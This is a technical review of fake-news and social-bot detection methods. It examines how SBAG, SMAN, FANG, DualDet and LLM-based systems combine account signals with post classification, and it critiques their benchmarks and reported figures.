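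The team then removed the most active sharers from the GossipCop graph. When they excluded users who had shared more than 10% of the articles in either class, SAFER's F1 fell from 94.7% to 81.9%. With the limit at 1%, it fell to 65.9%, below the text model, although a variant designed for hierarchical networks scored 72.1%. Recognition of familiar accounts probably explains a good part of the drop, but perhaps not all of it, because removing users also removes links that the model uses. Such recognition would be of little use against newly opened accounts.

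### SBAG, a rumour classifier with a bot detector

SBAG differs from these systems in using an explicit estimate of whether each account is a bot. Huang, Lv and colleagues (2022), in *Social Bot-Aware Graph Neural Network for Early Rumor Detection*, first trained a small neural network to make this estimate from the account's profile. On Twitter it uses 15 features, including the length of the username, the numbers of followers and posts, the age of the account and whether it is verified. With the features in a list $c$, the calculation is

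$$\tilde c=\tanh(W_c^{\top}c+b_c),\qquad \hat Y_u=\mathrm{softmax}(W_u^{\top}\tilde c+b_u)$$

Softmax turns the last two numbers into probabilities of "bot" and "human" that add up to 1. The probability of "bot" is the account's score, $s$.

The scorer was trained on 47,530 bots and as many humans, and it classified 94.4% of its test accounts correctly. But ten of its twelve data sources supplied only bots or only humans, so it may have learned partly to recognise the source. For Weibo, the team trained a version with ten features that are available on both Twitter and Weibo. Its accuracy was 93.5%, measured only on Twitter accounts.

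The scores enter the rumour classifier in two places. The first is the component that describes whoever published the post:

$$\hat C=\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat A\,C\,W+\hat s),\qquad \hat P=\hat C+P$$

Here $C$ describes the posts, $\hat A$ records who published each post, and $W$ contains learned weights. Each publisher's description has 100 numbers, and $\hat s$ adds the publisher's bot score to each. ReLU then turns negative numbers into zero. If one of the numbers is −0.5, a bot score of 0.1 raises it to −0.4, which ReLU turns into 0, while a score of 0.9 raises it to 0.4, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Finally, the classifier adds the publisher's initial description, $P$.

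The second place is the component for users who reply to each other. It uses attention, which lets a model give some neighbours more weight than others instead of taking a plain average. For each pair of linked accounts, SBAG calculates an attention value $z_{ij}$ from their descriptions, multiplies it by the mean of their bot scores, and converts the results into weights:

$$e_{ij}=\frac{s_i+s_j}{2},\qquad \hat z_{ij}=e_{ij}\,z_{ij},\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(\hat z_{ij})}{\sum_{t}\exp(\hat z_{it})}$$

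The sum covers account $i$ and all its neighbours. A high bot score moves $z_{ij}$ further from zero, so it increases the neighbour's weight when $z_{ij}$ is positive and reduces it when $z_{ij}$ is negative.

Suppose Ana has a bot score of 0.1 and has exchanged replies with Bo, who scores 0.9, and Cy, who scores 0.1. To isolate the effect of the scores, let all three attention values equal 2, and then −2.

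| Account | Mean score with Ana | Weight if $z=2$ | Weight if $z=-2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana herself | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Bo, probably a bot | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Cy | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.41 |

Without the bot scores, each account would have a weight of one third. Suppose each account's description is a single number: 1 for Ana, 5 for Bo and 2 for Cy. Ana's new description is the weighted sum of these numbers, which is 3.34 in the first case and 2.14 in the second, compared with 2.67 under equal weights. Using the bot scores therefore increases the same bot's influence on Ana's description in one case and reduces it in the other.

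Huang and colleagues present one example in which accounts with lower bot scores received more attention, and suggest that this helps the model learn better patterns. This would happen if the attention values were negative, but the equations don't guarantee that they are. The multiplication also affects obvious humans. If two accounts both score 0.001, their attention value shrinks almost to zero whatever it was before, so the model can hardly distinguish an important human reply from a trivial one. Adding a learned multiple of the bot score to $z_{ij}$ would avoid both problems. Training could then determine whether bots should get more or less weight, and the effect would be in the same direction for every pair.

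In the last step, SBAG weights the repliers by their relevance to the publisher. It then combines their descriptions with those of the publisher and the text to classify the post.

### How much the bot scores helped

Huang and colleagues tested SBAG on two Twitter datasets and one from Weibo. The Twitter task has four classes: non-rumours, true rumours, false rumours and unverified ones. SBAG beat the best earlier system by 2.4, 1.1 and 0.6 percentage points. It also stayed above 90% accuracy using only the interactions from a post's first three hours. The team then removed or altered one part at a time:

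| Version | Twitter15 | Twitter16 | Weibo16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SBAG | 0.938 | 0.946 | 0.957 |
| Random bot scores | 0.931 | 0.927 | 0.948 |
| No publisher component | 0.913 | 0.920 | 0.947 |
| No user interactions | 0.894 | 0.924 | 0.946 |
| Text only | 0.848 | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| No text | 0.658 | 0.723 | 0.919 |

Information about users clearly helps, since the full system beats text alone by 4 to 9 points. The bot scores account for much less. Replacing them with random numbers lowered accuracy by 0.7, 1.9 and 0.9 points. Based on the team's data split, the test sets should contain about 335, 184 and 1,049 posts, so the drops amount to roughly two, three or four, and nine more misclassified posts. The two Twitter differences could easily be due to chance.

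Removing the text lowered performance far more, by 28 points on Twitter15, 22 on Twitter16 and 4 on Weibo16. Removing user interactions lowered it by 4.4 points on Twitter15, but on the other two datasets the results were barely worse than with random bot scores.

Even these small differences may overstate how much the bot scores help. Replacing the scores with random numbers removes their information, but it also distorts the attention weights and adds noise to each publisher's description. A fairer test would give every account the same score, which would preserve the order of the attention values. If SBAG did almost as well with identical scores, the bot detector would be contributing very little.

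It is also doubtful that the scores measure automation. The scorer labelled most publishers of rumours as bots but very few publishers of non-rumours, whereas Wan and colleagues classified only 20% of MisBot's active publishers of misinformation as bots. The scorer's human examples included thousands of celebrities and verified users, so it may have learned to separate prominent accounts from obscure ones. That could still help to identify rumours if reliable news tends to come from prominent accounts, but it would penalize eyewitnesses with few followers.

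### When one direction is enough

A one-way pipeline makes sense if a platform already scores its accounts and only needs to judge posts. The account team can improve its detector without rebuilding the content classifier, though it should check that the new scores have a similar range. A reviewer can also see how much a verdict depended on the account score by changing the score and reclassifying the post. If the scores don't help, the platform can drop them from the classifier and keep its account detector.

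The builder should let the classifier learn what a high bot score means for each kind of content, since on MisBot a high score would have been weak evidence that a post was true. The pipeline should also give the classifier the bot probability rather than a yes-or-no label. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how people respond to fake news on Twitter, notes that researchers have used Botometer cut-offs from 0.25 to 0.76. An account that scores 0.5 would therefore count as a bot in some studies and a human in others.

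A one-way pipeline does little to improve a platform's judgements about accounts, because it can't use an account's long record of hoaxes to correct that account's score. Training one model for both tasks is attractive because it allows this correction.

### Accounts without a history

New accounts are a problem for any system that relies on past behaviour. Karnam, Kundu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Challenges in Fake News Detection*, measured how serious it is on Fakeddit, a collection of Reddit posts. They trained on older posts and tested on newer ones, and described each user by their earlier exchanges with other users. For accounts missing from the training data, the basic version used the average description of all known users. These are the accuracies with one common type of graph neural network:

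| Known users among those who posted or commented | Text of post and comments | With user descriptions | With estimates for new users |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Some, up to half | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

User descriptions greatly improved the system's performance when at least some of the users involved were already known to it. When all the users were new, the descriptions made it perform worse than using no user information. Part of the improvement may come from the dataset, because its posts are drawn from 22 Reddit forums and a user's past exchanges can reveal which forums they visit.

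Posts without any known users made up 18% of the test set but 29% of its fake posts, so the account signal was missing or misleading in a group where fake posts were unusually common. This problem isn't visible in the overall accuracy, which rose from 0.77 to 0.85 when the team added the user descriptions.

The last column shows the team's remedy, UEN. For a new user who writes a post, UEN finds the most similar posts in the training data and averages the descriptions of the people who wrote them. For a new commenter, it looks for similar comments under similar posts and also uses the preceding conversation. This raised accuracy to 0.72 on posts where everyone was new. But the estimate depends entirely on what the newcomer wrote and where, so it gives no information about who they are. A real person who joins Reddit to ask about a popular hoax could be given the description of the people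 who spread it.

Another approach is to simulate an audience before a story has a real one. *Ahead of the Spread* (2026) describes AVOID, which builds personas from real social media comments and has language models play them. These simulated users spread and check the story, and the classifier uses the result. This may help the classifier find clues in the text, but it can't reveal that 300 accounts created on the same day are sharing the story.

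Accounts can also lack data because they have disappeared. Karami and colleagues could obtain bot scores for only 66.9% of 96,836 accounts that had endorsed cancer misinformation. Twitter had suspended another 14.2%, and 13.3% no longer existed. Most of the rest were private. Dou and colleagues filled such gaps by giving each missing account random tweets from other people who had shared the same story. This kept the repost tree intact, but it made a suspended bot look like a typical person who had shared the story. A safer approach is to add an input that marks the history as unknown, and to hide the history in some training examples so that the classifier learns to work without it.

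### One wrong score, many wrong verdicts

A wrong account score affects everything the account posts, whereas a content classifier's misreading of a sentence usually affects only one post. Suppose a journalist publishes 200 posts a month, and the content classifier gives each a 5% chance of being false. The account detector mistakes the journalist for a bot, and the pipeline applies the likelihood ratio of 2.4 from FakeNewsNet. The odds for each post rise from 0.053 to 0.126, which is a probability of 11%. If the platform sends every post above 10% to fact-checkers, all 200 will join the queue.

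Such mistakes can be very common. In the French study, researchers checked all 272 accounts in their sample that Botometer had scored above 0.4, and suspected only 11 of being bots. People often fail to recognise bots, so the true number may be higher. But if the researchers' judgement was roughly right, a pipeline with that cut-off would have treated more than 200 real people as bots.

Averaging over many sharers reduces the effect of isolated errors. If one of 50 sharers gets a score of 0.9 instead of 0.1, the average rises by only 0.016. Averaging doesn't help when the detector makes the same mistake about a whole group, such as fans who repost constantly or activists who share a slogan. It also can't help SBAG's publisher component, because a post has only one publisher.

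Links between accounts can spread an error further or let an operator exploit the system. Xu, Hu and colleagues point out in *TRUST* that bots interact with real users to form deceptive connections. In a system like Us-DeFake, these links could make a bot look more credible and the people it contacts less credible. *Noise-filtering Enhanced Graph Transformer* proposes removing irrelevant users from the propagation graph before classifying the story. This could limit the damage from stray connections, but the filter may miss connections that an operator has designed to look normal.

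A platform can contain these errors by limiting how much an account score can change a post's estimated probability of being fake, and by never counting the resulting verdict as new evidence against the account. Otherwise, the journalist's 200 flagged posts would appear to confirm that the account was suspicious. When the platform corrects an account score, it should also re-evaluate the posts that the old score affected.

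## Training one model to judge both posts and accounts

A model with two outputs can, at least in principle, use an account's posts to correct the account's score, which a one-way pipeline can't do. It uses some of the same layers to represent posts and accounts, then passes the representations to two small final components. One estimates the probability that a post is false, and the other the probability that an account is fake. Training adjusts the shared layers to serve both outputs, which is called multi-task learning.

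A model with two outputs needs account labels only during training, whereas SBAG needs a bot score every time it classifies a post. *All-in-one* (Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga, 2018) recommends multi-task learning for cases like this, where useful information can serve as a label for a second task instead of as an input to the first.

### The combined loss

Training reduces a loss, which is a number that grows as the predictions get worse. A model with two outputs has two losses, and the usual approach is to add them:

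$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{post}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{account}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the account task counts toward the total loss. Each task's loss is normally the cross-entropy, which for one case is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct label. Suppose the model gives a false post an 80% chance of being false and its fake author a 40% chance of being fake. The losses are 0.22 for the post and 0.92 for the account. With $\lambda=0.5$, the total is 0.22 + 0.46 = 0.68, so the account still contributes most of the loss that training tries to reduce.

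A training example doesn't need both a post label and an account label. Kochkina and colleagues trained one model to spot rumours, classify replies by their stance (such as support or denial) and judge whether rumours were true, although only a small part of their data had stance labels. When an example lacked a label for a task, that task added nothing to the loss. The same method could train a model on fact-checked posts from one dataset and labelled bots from another. But because each dataset would train only one task, the shared layers might learn to recognise which dataset an example came from.

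The builder should average each task's loss over its labelled cases before choosing $\lambda$. If the losses were summed instead, 2,000 labelled posts and 100,000 labelled accounts would give the account task 50 times as many terms, so $\lambda=1$ would not weight the two tasks equally.

### Hard and soft parameter sharing

In hard parameter sharing, both tasks use the same hidden layers and only the final components differ. Kochkina and colleagues describe this as the most common approach. It gives the shared layers more examples to learn from and makes them less likely to fit the quirks of either task.

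In soft parameter sharing, each task has its own network, but training discourages the two from drifting apart. One version adds a penalty for the difference between their weights, $\theta_p$ for posts and $\theta_a$ for accounts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{post}}(\theta_p)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{account}}(\theta_a)+\mu\,\lVert\theta_p-\theta_a\rVert^2$$

If $\mu$ is zero, these are two separate classifiers. As $\mu$ grows, they approach hard sharing.

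A third option gives each task private layers as well as a common set. Wu, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Different Absorption from the Same Sharing*, built such a model for fake news and stance, and added a filter between the common layers and each task. For fake news, the filter is

$$g=\sigma(W H+b),\qquad G=g\odot H$$

where $H$ is the output of the common layers, $\sigma$ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists number by number. A gate near 0 blocks a feature for that task, while the other task can still use it.

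### Negative transfer

Wu and colleagues added the filter because shared features can cause errors in a task that doesn't need them. Researchers call it negative transfer when training on a second task worsens performance on the first. Kochkina and colleagues cite earlier work on language tasks which found that multi-task learning helps only with some combinations of tasks.

Two tasks can harm each other when they compete for limited capacity in the model's shared layers. A feature that means different things for each task isn't enough to cause harm, because separate final components can give it weights of opposite sign. On MisBot, for example, heavy automated reposting would suggest that an account is a bot and, weakly, that the post is true.

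Suppose those layers can keep only one number about each account, a mixture of its posting rate (useful for finding bots) and the quality of its sources (useful for judging posts). Let $w$ be the share given to posting rate. The post task would prefer $w=0$ and the account task $w=1$, so take their losses to be $w^2$ and $(1-w)^2$. The combined loss is lowest at $w=\lambda/(1+\lambda)$:

| $\lambda$ | Share given to posting rate | Post loss | Account loss |
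|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

Two separate models would each have a loss of zero, and so would a joint model that could store two numbers. This is why a larger model can sometimes fix negative transfer. A larger model doesn't help if errors in the account labels correlate with content, because the shared layers will then learn the annotators' bias and pass it to the post task.

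Wu and colleagues gave fake news a weight of 0.6, and their model beat the best rival's F1 by 0.9 points on the rumour dataset RumourEval and by 1.3 on PHEME, another rumour dataset. These gains are weak evidence for the filter. All seven rivals' accuracies on RumourEval are multiples of 1/21, which suggests they were tested on only 21 conversations, so one more correct answer would raise accuracy by almost five points. The new model's accuracy of 81.48% is not a multiple of 1/21, so it may have been tested on different conversations.

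### A network for articles, creators and subjects

*FAKEDETECTOR* (Zhang, Dong and Yu, 2018) describes an early model with more than one output. It predicts credibility ratings for statements, the people and groups who made them, and their subjects, such as health and the economy. Its dataset contains 14,055 statements that PolitiFact had rated, from 3,634 people and groups, on 152 subjects.

Each article, creator and subject has a unit that combines its own text, $x$, with information from its neighbours. For an article, $z$ is the average output of the units for its subjects and $t$ is the output of its creator's unit. Two gates filter these inputs:

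$$\tilde z=\sigma(W_f[x,z,t])\otimes z,\qquad \tilde t=\sigma(W_e[x,z,t])\otimes t$$

If one of the creator's numbers is 0.8 and its gate is 0.25, the article receives 0.2. Two more gates control how much of the filtered and original inputs to use. The outputs then pass to neighbouring units, so information also travels from articles back to creators. Zhang and colleagues call the network "diffusive" for this reason. Training minimises the sum of the three losses, which count equally, plus a penalty on large model weights.

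With a tenth of the training data, the model classified 63% of articles correctly when separating the three better ratings from the three worse ones, and 28% when choosing among all six. Zhang and colleagues report that it beat the rival systems on both tasks. They didn't compare the model with the same network trained on articles alone, so the experiment can't show whether predicting creators helped.

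The creator labels weren't independent of the statement labels. Zhang and colleagues converted PolitiFact's ratings to scores from 1 to 6, averaged the scores of each creator's statements and rounded the result, so a creator with a single statement has the same label as that statement. The labels also don't measure whether an account is authentic. The creators include Barack Obama and Donald Trump, and a politician who often says false things under their own name would score lower than a fake account that posts only accurate news.

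### SMAN and the credibility of users

In *Early Detection of Fake News by Utilizing the Credibility of News, Publishers*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2020) tried this approach on the same three rumour datasets as SBAG. Their model, SMAN, has separate outputs for the story, its publisher and the users who reposted it.

SMAN starts with a random list of numbers for every publisher, user and story, which training then adjusts. It updates a publisher's list by attention over stories. In simplified form, the weight of story $j$ for publisher $i$ is

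$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(a_{ij}\,n_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(a_{ik}\,n_{ik})}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ measures how well the two lists match, and $n_{ij}$ is zero unless the publisher posted the story. A similar step uses the repost network to describe users. SMAN then combines the publisher, the reposters and the text to classify the story.

The equation gives some weight even to stories the publisher didn't post, because their score is 0 and $\exp(0)=1$. Among the 1,490 stories in Twitter15, a publisher's only story would get a weight of about 0.5% if its score were 2. Unless the team's code excludes the other stories, attention alone would make the publisher look much like the average of the whole dataset. SMAN reduces this effect by adding the publisher's original list back in afterwards.

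Yuan and colleagues added the three losses without weights. Removing the credibility tasks lowered accuracy considerably:

| Version | Twitter15 | Twitter16 | Weibo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SMAN | 0.929 | 0.935 | 0.951 |
| No publisher credibility | 0.887 | 0.913 | 0.930 |
| No user credibility | 0.905 | 0.880 | 0.938 |
| Neither | 0.863 | 0.851 | 0.911 |
| GLAN, the best earlier system | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.946 |

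Adding the two extra tasks raised SMAN's score by 4 to 8 points, or roughly 22, 15 and 42 more correctly classified stories in the three test sets. That is much more than SBAG gained from its bot scores. But SMAN without the extra tasks did worse than GLAN, so the full model beat the best earlier system by only 0.5 to 3.3 points.

The credibility labels again came from the stories. Yuan and colleagues labelled a publisher or user "reliable" if none of their stories in the training set was fake or unverified, "unreliable" if all were, and "uncertain" if only some were. On Twitter15, 276,663 users made 331,612 reposts, so at least four-fifths of them must have reposted only one story. For those users, the label depends only on whether that story was fake or unverified, so predicting a user's credibility is largely the same task as classifying the story.

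Repeating the answer can still help a model because it forces the publisher's list of numbers to record the publisher's history, which the story loss alone may do poorly when there are few stories. However, this gave SMAN no information about who runs an account. A person who once reposted a hoax in good faith counts as unreliable. *Beyond News Contents* (2017) describes less credible users as including both malicious accounts and ordinary people who are vulnerable to fake news. Since SMAN identifies accounts by ID number, it has only a random list of numbers for a new account.

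### FANG and the stance of users

Nguyen, Sugiyama and colleagues (2020), in *FANG*, used extra training tasks without labelling accounts at all. Their graph contained 1,054 fact-checked articles, 442 news sources and 54,461 Twitter users. FANG describes each node from its own text and a sample of its neighbours, so it can handle an account that was missing during training. For each article, it also reads the sequence of reactions, including who reacted, when and with what stance. It adds three losses:

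- **Proximity** rewards similar descriptions for nodes that are close in the graph, such as users who follow each other, and different descriptions for distant ones.
- **Stance** rewards descriptions that allow the model to predict whether a user supported an article, denied it or just passed it on.
- **News** is the usual loss for predicting whether the article is fake.

The stance labels came from another classifier, which Nguyen and colleagues trained and tested on 2,527 pairs of texts. It was right 89% of the time. The labels describe a user's opinion of an article, so they don't copy the fact-checker's verdict, but they also don't show whether the user is authentic.

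FANG reached an AUC of 0.752. AUC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen fake article as more likely to be fake than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. A text-only model scored 0.553, and a version of CSI scored 0.691. Removing the stance loss lowered FANG's AUC by 0.033 when it was trained on 30% of the data, 0.039 with 50%, and 0.011 with 90%. An extra task is most useful when labelled articles are scarce, as they usually are with fact-checks.

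Nguyen and colleagues also tested the descriptions on separately collected ratings of 232 news sources, mainly to predict which sources were generally factual. They reached an AUC of 0.805, compared with 0.584 for a simpler baseline. This shows that learning to judge articles can produce useful information about their publishers. They mention detecting malicious users as a related task but did not test it.

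The proximity loss could harm that task. It is based on the assumption that connected accounts behave alike, so a bot that follows hundreds of real people would get a description like theirs. Anyone who adds an account output to FANG should check whether that output improves when the proximity loss is switched off.

| System | Prediction about people or publishers | Source of the labels | Independent of the posts' truth labels? |
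|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Credibility of creators | Average rating of their statements | No |
| SMAN | Credibility of publishers and users | Their stories in the training set | No |
| FANG | Users' stance on articles | Another classifier | Yes, but not a label of accounts |

### DualDet, with independent labels for stance and bots

A proper test needs two labels, neither of which is derived from the other. *DualDet* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides such labels for stance and automation, which makes its benchmark the closest large one to the joint task, though it doesn't record whether posts are true.

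Niu and colleagues selected the TwiBot-22 accounts that had posted about Joe Biden, Donald Trump or vaccines. Their full dataset has 124,802 accounts and 333,646 tweets, and 22,906 of the accounts have stance labels. The bot labels, including their errors, come from TwiBot-22.

| Subject | Labelled accounts | Bots | Largest stance group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden | 7,452 | 7.62% | In favour, 60% |
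| Trump | 9,951 | 6.27% | Against, 66% |
| Vaccines | 5,503 | 25.55% | In favour, 69% |

Two annotators judged each account's stance, and a third settled disagreements. Niu and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa above 0.9, but only for accounts labeled as for or against. The annotators disagreed on 16% of accounts, which would give a kappa of about 0.7 across all three classes. For many accounts, the annotators also considered the stance of the people the account followed, which favors any model that uses the same links.

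The two labels are related, but not closely. Of the bots discussing Trump, 74% were against him, compared with 65% of the humans. Learning that an account opposes Trump therefore raises the probability that it is a bot only from 6.3% to 7.1%. The link is stronger for vaccines, where 5% of bots and 14% of humans took no clear position. Learning that an account took no clear position lowers the probability that it is a bot from 26% to 11%. Bots interacted mostly with humans and rarely with each other, so the worry about FANG's proximity loss is realistic.

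Niu and colleagues tested graph models, language models and two existing multi-task models. These are the averages over the three subjects for the strongest of each type, as printed:

| Model | Type | Bots: F | Bots: accuracy | Stance: F | Stance: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGT | Graph model | 59.9 | 89.5 | – | – |
| TPDG | Specialist stance model | – | – | 51.3 | 54.9 |
| COLA | Language-model agents with different roles | 49.3 | 67.2 | 76.8 | 74.4 |
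| MTIN | Multi-task | 49.8 | 84.3 | 59.3 | 66.5 |

Graph models performed best at detecting bots, and language models at detecting stance. The multi-task models did not consistently beat the single-task ones. Niu and colleagues suggest that simply training on both tasks together doesn't help much because they depend on different evidence, network structure for bots and meaning for stance.

### Arithmetic on the DualDet results

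The bot results can't all be what the table says they are. It defines F for bots as macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for bots and humans. For either class, F1 depends on the correct answers in that class, $C$, and the total number of errors, $E$:

$$F_1=\frac{2C}{2C+E}$$

On the Biden dataset, a model called LMBot has an accuracy of 91.99% and an F of 2.53%, which makes sense as the F1 for bots alone. It can't be the macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for humans and bots. A model with LMBot's accuracy must have a macro-F1 of at least 47.9%, whatever the share of bots, because that is the score when all its correct answers fall in one class. Even calling every account human, which would be right for 92.38% of them, would give an F1 of 96.0% for humans and zero for bots, for a macro-F1 of 48.0%. If 2.53% is the F1 for bots, LMBot found about one of the roughly 85 bots in a test set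 of 1,118 accounts.

That reading doesn't rescue the Trump results. HGT has an accuracy of 88.50% there and an F of 77.66%. If F is the F1 for bots, then

$$C=\frac{0.7766\times 11.50}{2\times(1-0.7766)}\approx 20.0$$

so correctly identified bots alone would make up 20% of the test accounts, when only 6.27% of the labelled accounts are bots. If F is macro-F1, the best case is that HGT found every bot and all its errors were humans. The F1 scores would be 52.2% for bots and 93.5% for humans, an average of 72.8%, which is still too low. Reaching 77.66% would take a bot share of at least 9.4%. In a random test set of about 1,490 accounts that means 140 bots, where the dataset's own figures predict 94. Chance is very unlikely to produce such a gap.

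Some of the other rows fit macro-F1 well, but they reveal models that had hardly learned the task:

| Result | Accuracy | Printed F | Same as |
|---|---|---|---|
| MG-SIN (multi-task), Trump | 95.02 | 48.72 | Calling everyone human, with 5.0% bots |
| MG-SIN, vaccines | 62.19 | 38.35 | Calling everyone human, with 37.8% bots |
| MTIN, Biden | 92.42 | 48.01 | Calling everyone human, with 7.6% bots |
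| DeepSeek (language model), Biden | 8.59 | 8.18 | Calling nearly everyone a bot |

The table therefore seems to report F1 for bots in the graph models' rows and macro-F1 in the others. It also seems to combine results from different test sets, since MG-SIN's results on Trump imply about 5% bots and HGT's imply at least 9.4%.

### Conclusions that survive

Graph models probably do detect bots better, and the printed F scores may understate their lead. On Biden, GPT-3.5's F of 50.6% is higher than HGT's 33.7%, but if HGT's figure is the F1 for bots, its macro-F1 would be about 66%. The size of the lead will remain unknown until someone scores every model on the same accounts.

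The stance results show no such contradiction. COLA's average F was 25 points higher than the best specialist model's, but its advantage in accuracy over a trivial rule is smaller. On Trump, it labelled 73% of accounts correctly, while labelling every account "against" would be correct for 66%.

The benchmark's least secure conclusion is that multi-task learning fails. In three of their six bot results, the multi-task models did no better than a program that flags nobody. MG-SIN classified only 22% of vaccine stances correctly, while labelling everyone "in favour" would have got 69% right. Both models were designed for stance detection, and Niu and colleagues kept the settings from the original papers. Because the benchmark doesn't compare either model with a version of itself trained on one task, its results don't rule out that bot and stance labels can help each other.

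The dataset is still useful because it is public and, unlike MGTAB, includes the text of the tweets. Researchers can rerun the models, and they could match the tweets to fact-checks to add the missing labels for whether each tweet is true.

### A language model that reads everything

A third approach is to give a large language model the post, the author's profile, some earlier posts and a description of the network in one prompt, and ask it to judge both the post and the account. This avoids training shared layers and needs few joint labels. The model can also use evidence that is hard to turn into features, such as clumsy Hebrew in the profile of someone who claims to be Israeli. DualDet provides little evidence of how well this would work now, because it used GPT-3.5, which dates from 2022.

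The network is the difficult part, since thousands of reposts won't fit usefully into a prompt. *Reasoning through Evolution* (2026) addresses this with meta-paths, which are patterns of relations in a heterogeneous graph, such as "post, account that shared it, another post by that account". The system searches for informative patterns automatically, whereas earlier graph models relied on a fixed set chosen by hand. It then gives the resulting evidence and worked examples to a language model whose weights stay fixed. The paper cites earlier findings that language models do poorly at detecting fake news with no examples or only a few. It presents its method, which judges news but not accounts, as the first to let a fixed language model use propagation in this way.

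For accounts, Zhao and Qi (2026), in *MAG-Bot*, turned TwiBot-22 records into dossiers containing profile details, statistics on behaviour, context and recent tweets. They compared a single language model with a team of model-based agents that each examined one kind of evidence:

| Measure on 585 test accounts | Single model | Team of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.585 | 0.702 |
| Recall | 0.599 | 0.829 |
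| F1 | 0.675 | 0.803 |

Zhao and Qi credit the gain mainly to better specialists for behaviour and context. But the single model's three scores are possible only if about 72% of the test accounts were bots, compared with 14% in TwiBot-22 as a whole. Labelling every account a bot would then give an accuracy of 0.72 and an F1 of 0.84, both higher than the team of agents' scores.

The scores also imply that the team found more bots largely by flagging more accounts. Precision barely changed, at about 0.77 and 0.78, while the share of humans wrongly flagged rose from 45% to around 60%. On a platform with 10,000 accounts, 500 of them fake, a detector with those error rates would flag about 415 fakes and 5,700 real users, so only 7% of the accounts it flagged would be fake.

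A language model can also play a smaller role by supplying labels to a graph model. *Synergizing LLMs with Global Label Propagation for Multimodal Fake News Detection* (2025) describes a system in which a language model labels posts and a graph spreads those labels to similar posts. The system performed best when it used only the 5% of labels in which the language model was most confident. Adding more labels did not improve the results and sometimes worsened them, because the extra labels contained more errors. The same approach could work for accounts, with the graph model handling the network evidence that DualDet's language models lacked.

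Neither *Reasoning through Evolution* nor MAG-Bot returns verdicts on both posts and accounts, so neither shows whether a current model judges posts better when it also sees accounts, or accounts better when it also sees posts. A builder who wants to try a joint model should first have ordinary software count the network evidence, since "212 of the 300 sharers joined on the same day" is more useful than 300 profiles. As with a pipeline, the builder can then ask the model for the probability that the post is fake with and without the account evidence, to show a reviewer how much the verdict depends on who posted the claim.

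## Splitting the data so that the test is fair

Researchers usually test a classifier by splitting a dataset at random, typically with 70% of the cases for training, 10% for choosing settings (validation), and 20% for testing. The test score should show how well the classifier would do on new cases, but leakage and shortcuts can inflate it. Leakage is information in the training data or features that the classifier wouldn't have in real use. A shortcut is a feature that separates the classes only because of how the data was collected. A random split doesn't prevent either problem, and both occur in the benchmarks for accounts and for posts.

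### Bot datasets that one question can solve

Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, classified accounts with shallow decision trees, which use a series of yes/no questions, in this case at most four in a row. On cresci-2017, a popular dataset of 3,474 humans and 10,894 bots, a single question gave an accuracy of 0.98. The best neural network was only two points better, and calling every account a bot would have scored 0.76.

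One way to tell the dataset's humans from its bots is to check whether an account ever tweeted the word "earthquake". This works because the humans came from an earlier project on natural disasters, in which an automated account replied to people who had tweeted the word and asked about their situation. The check identifies people who took part in that project, so it doesn't help find bots elsewhere.

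Other datasets have similar flaws. On TwiBot-20, classifying accounts by whether they are verified gives an accuracy of 0.82, five points below the best model, partly because the dataset's builders automatically labelled verified accounts as human. On caverlee-2011, a two-level decision tree that relies on the date an account was created reaches 0.91. The dataset's builders spent about eight months collecting active spam accounts, most of which were new.

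Hays and colleagues tested whether combining datasets helps, using a leave-one-dataset-out test. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on nine datasets and tested it on the tenth, holding out each dataset in turn. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bots and the share of humans classified correctly, so random guessing scores 0.50.

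| Dataset held out | Accounts from the other nine | Accounts from the held-out dataset |
|---|---|---|
| gilani-2017 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| rtbust-2019 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| twibot-2020 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| feedback-2019 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| stock-2018 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| caverlee-2011 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| yang-2013 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| midterm-2018 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| cresci-2015 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| cresci-2017 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

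In seven of the ten cases, the forest did little better than guessing. The three exceptions share data with other datasets or were collected in similar ways. For example, cresci-2015 and cresci-2017 contain the same purchased fake followers, so holding out one dataset still leaves those accounts in the training data.

Adding more datasets of this kind is unlikely to help. A shallow decision tree identified which of seven collections a spam bot came from with an accuracy of 0.97, so even bots of one type look different depending on who collected them. This adds to the doubts about SBAG's bot scorer. *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026) reports that detectors still often perform worse on unseen datasets, partly because the datasets differ in topic, collection period and available features.

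### Posts about the same event

Rumour datasets have a different weakness, because many of their posts are about the same event and share its label. Twitter15 and Twitter16 were built by searching Twitter for keywords about events that had already been checked, and every post found was given the label of its event. Twitter15's 1,490 posts therefore cover only 298 events. The largest, the death of the actor Paul Walker, has 80 posts, all labelled true, and 78 of them contain his name. A random split scatters these posts across the training and test sets, so a classifier can do well by learning that "paul walker" means "true".

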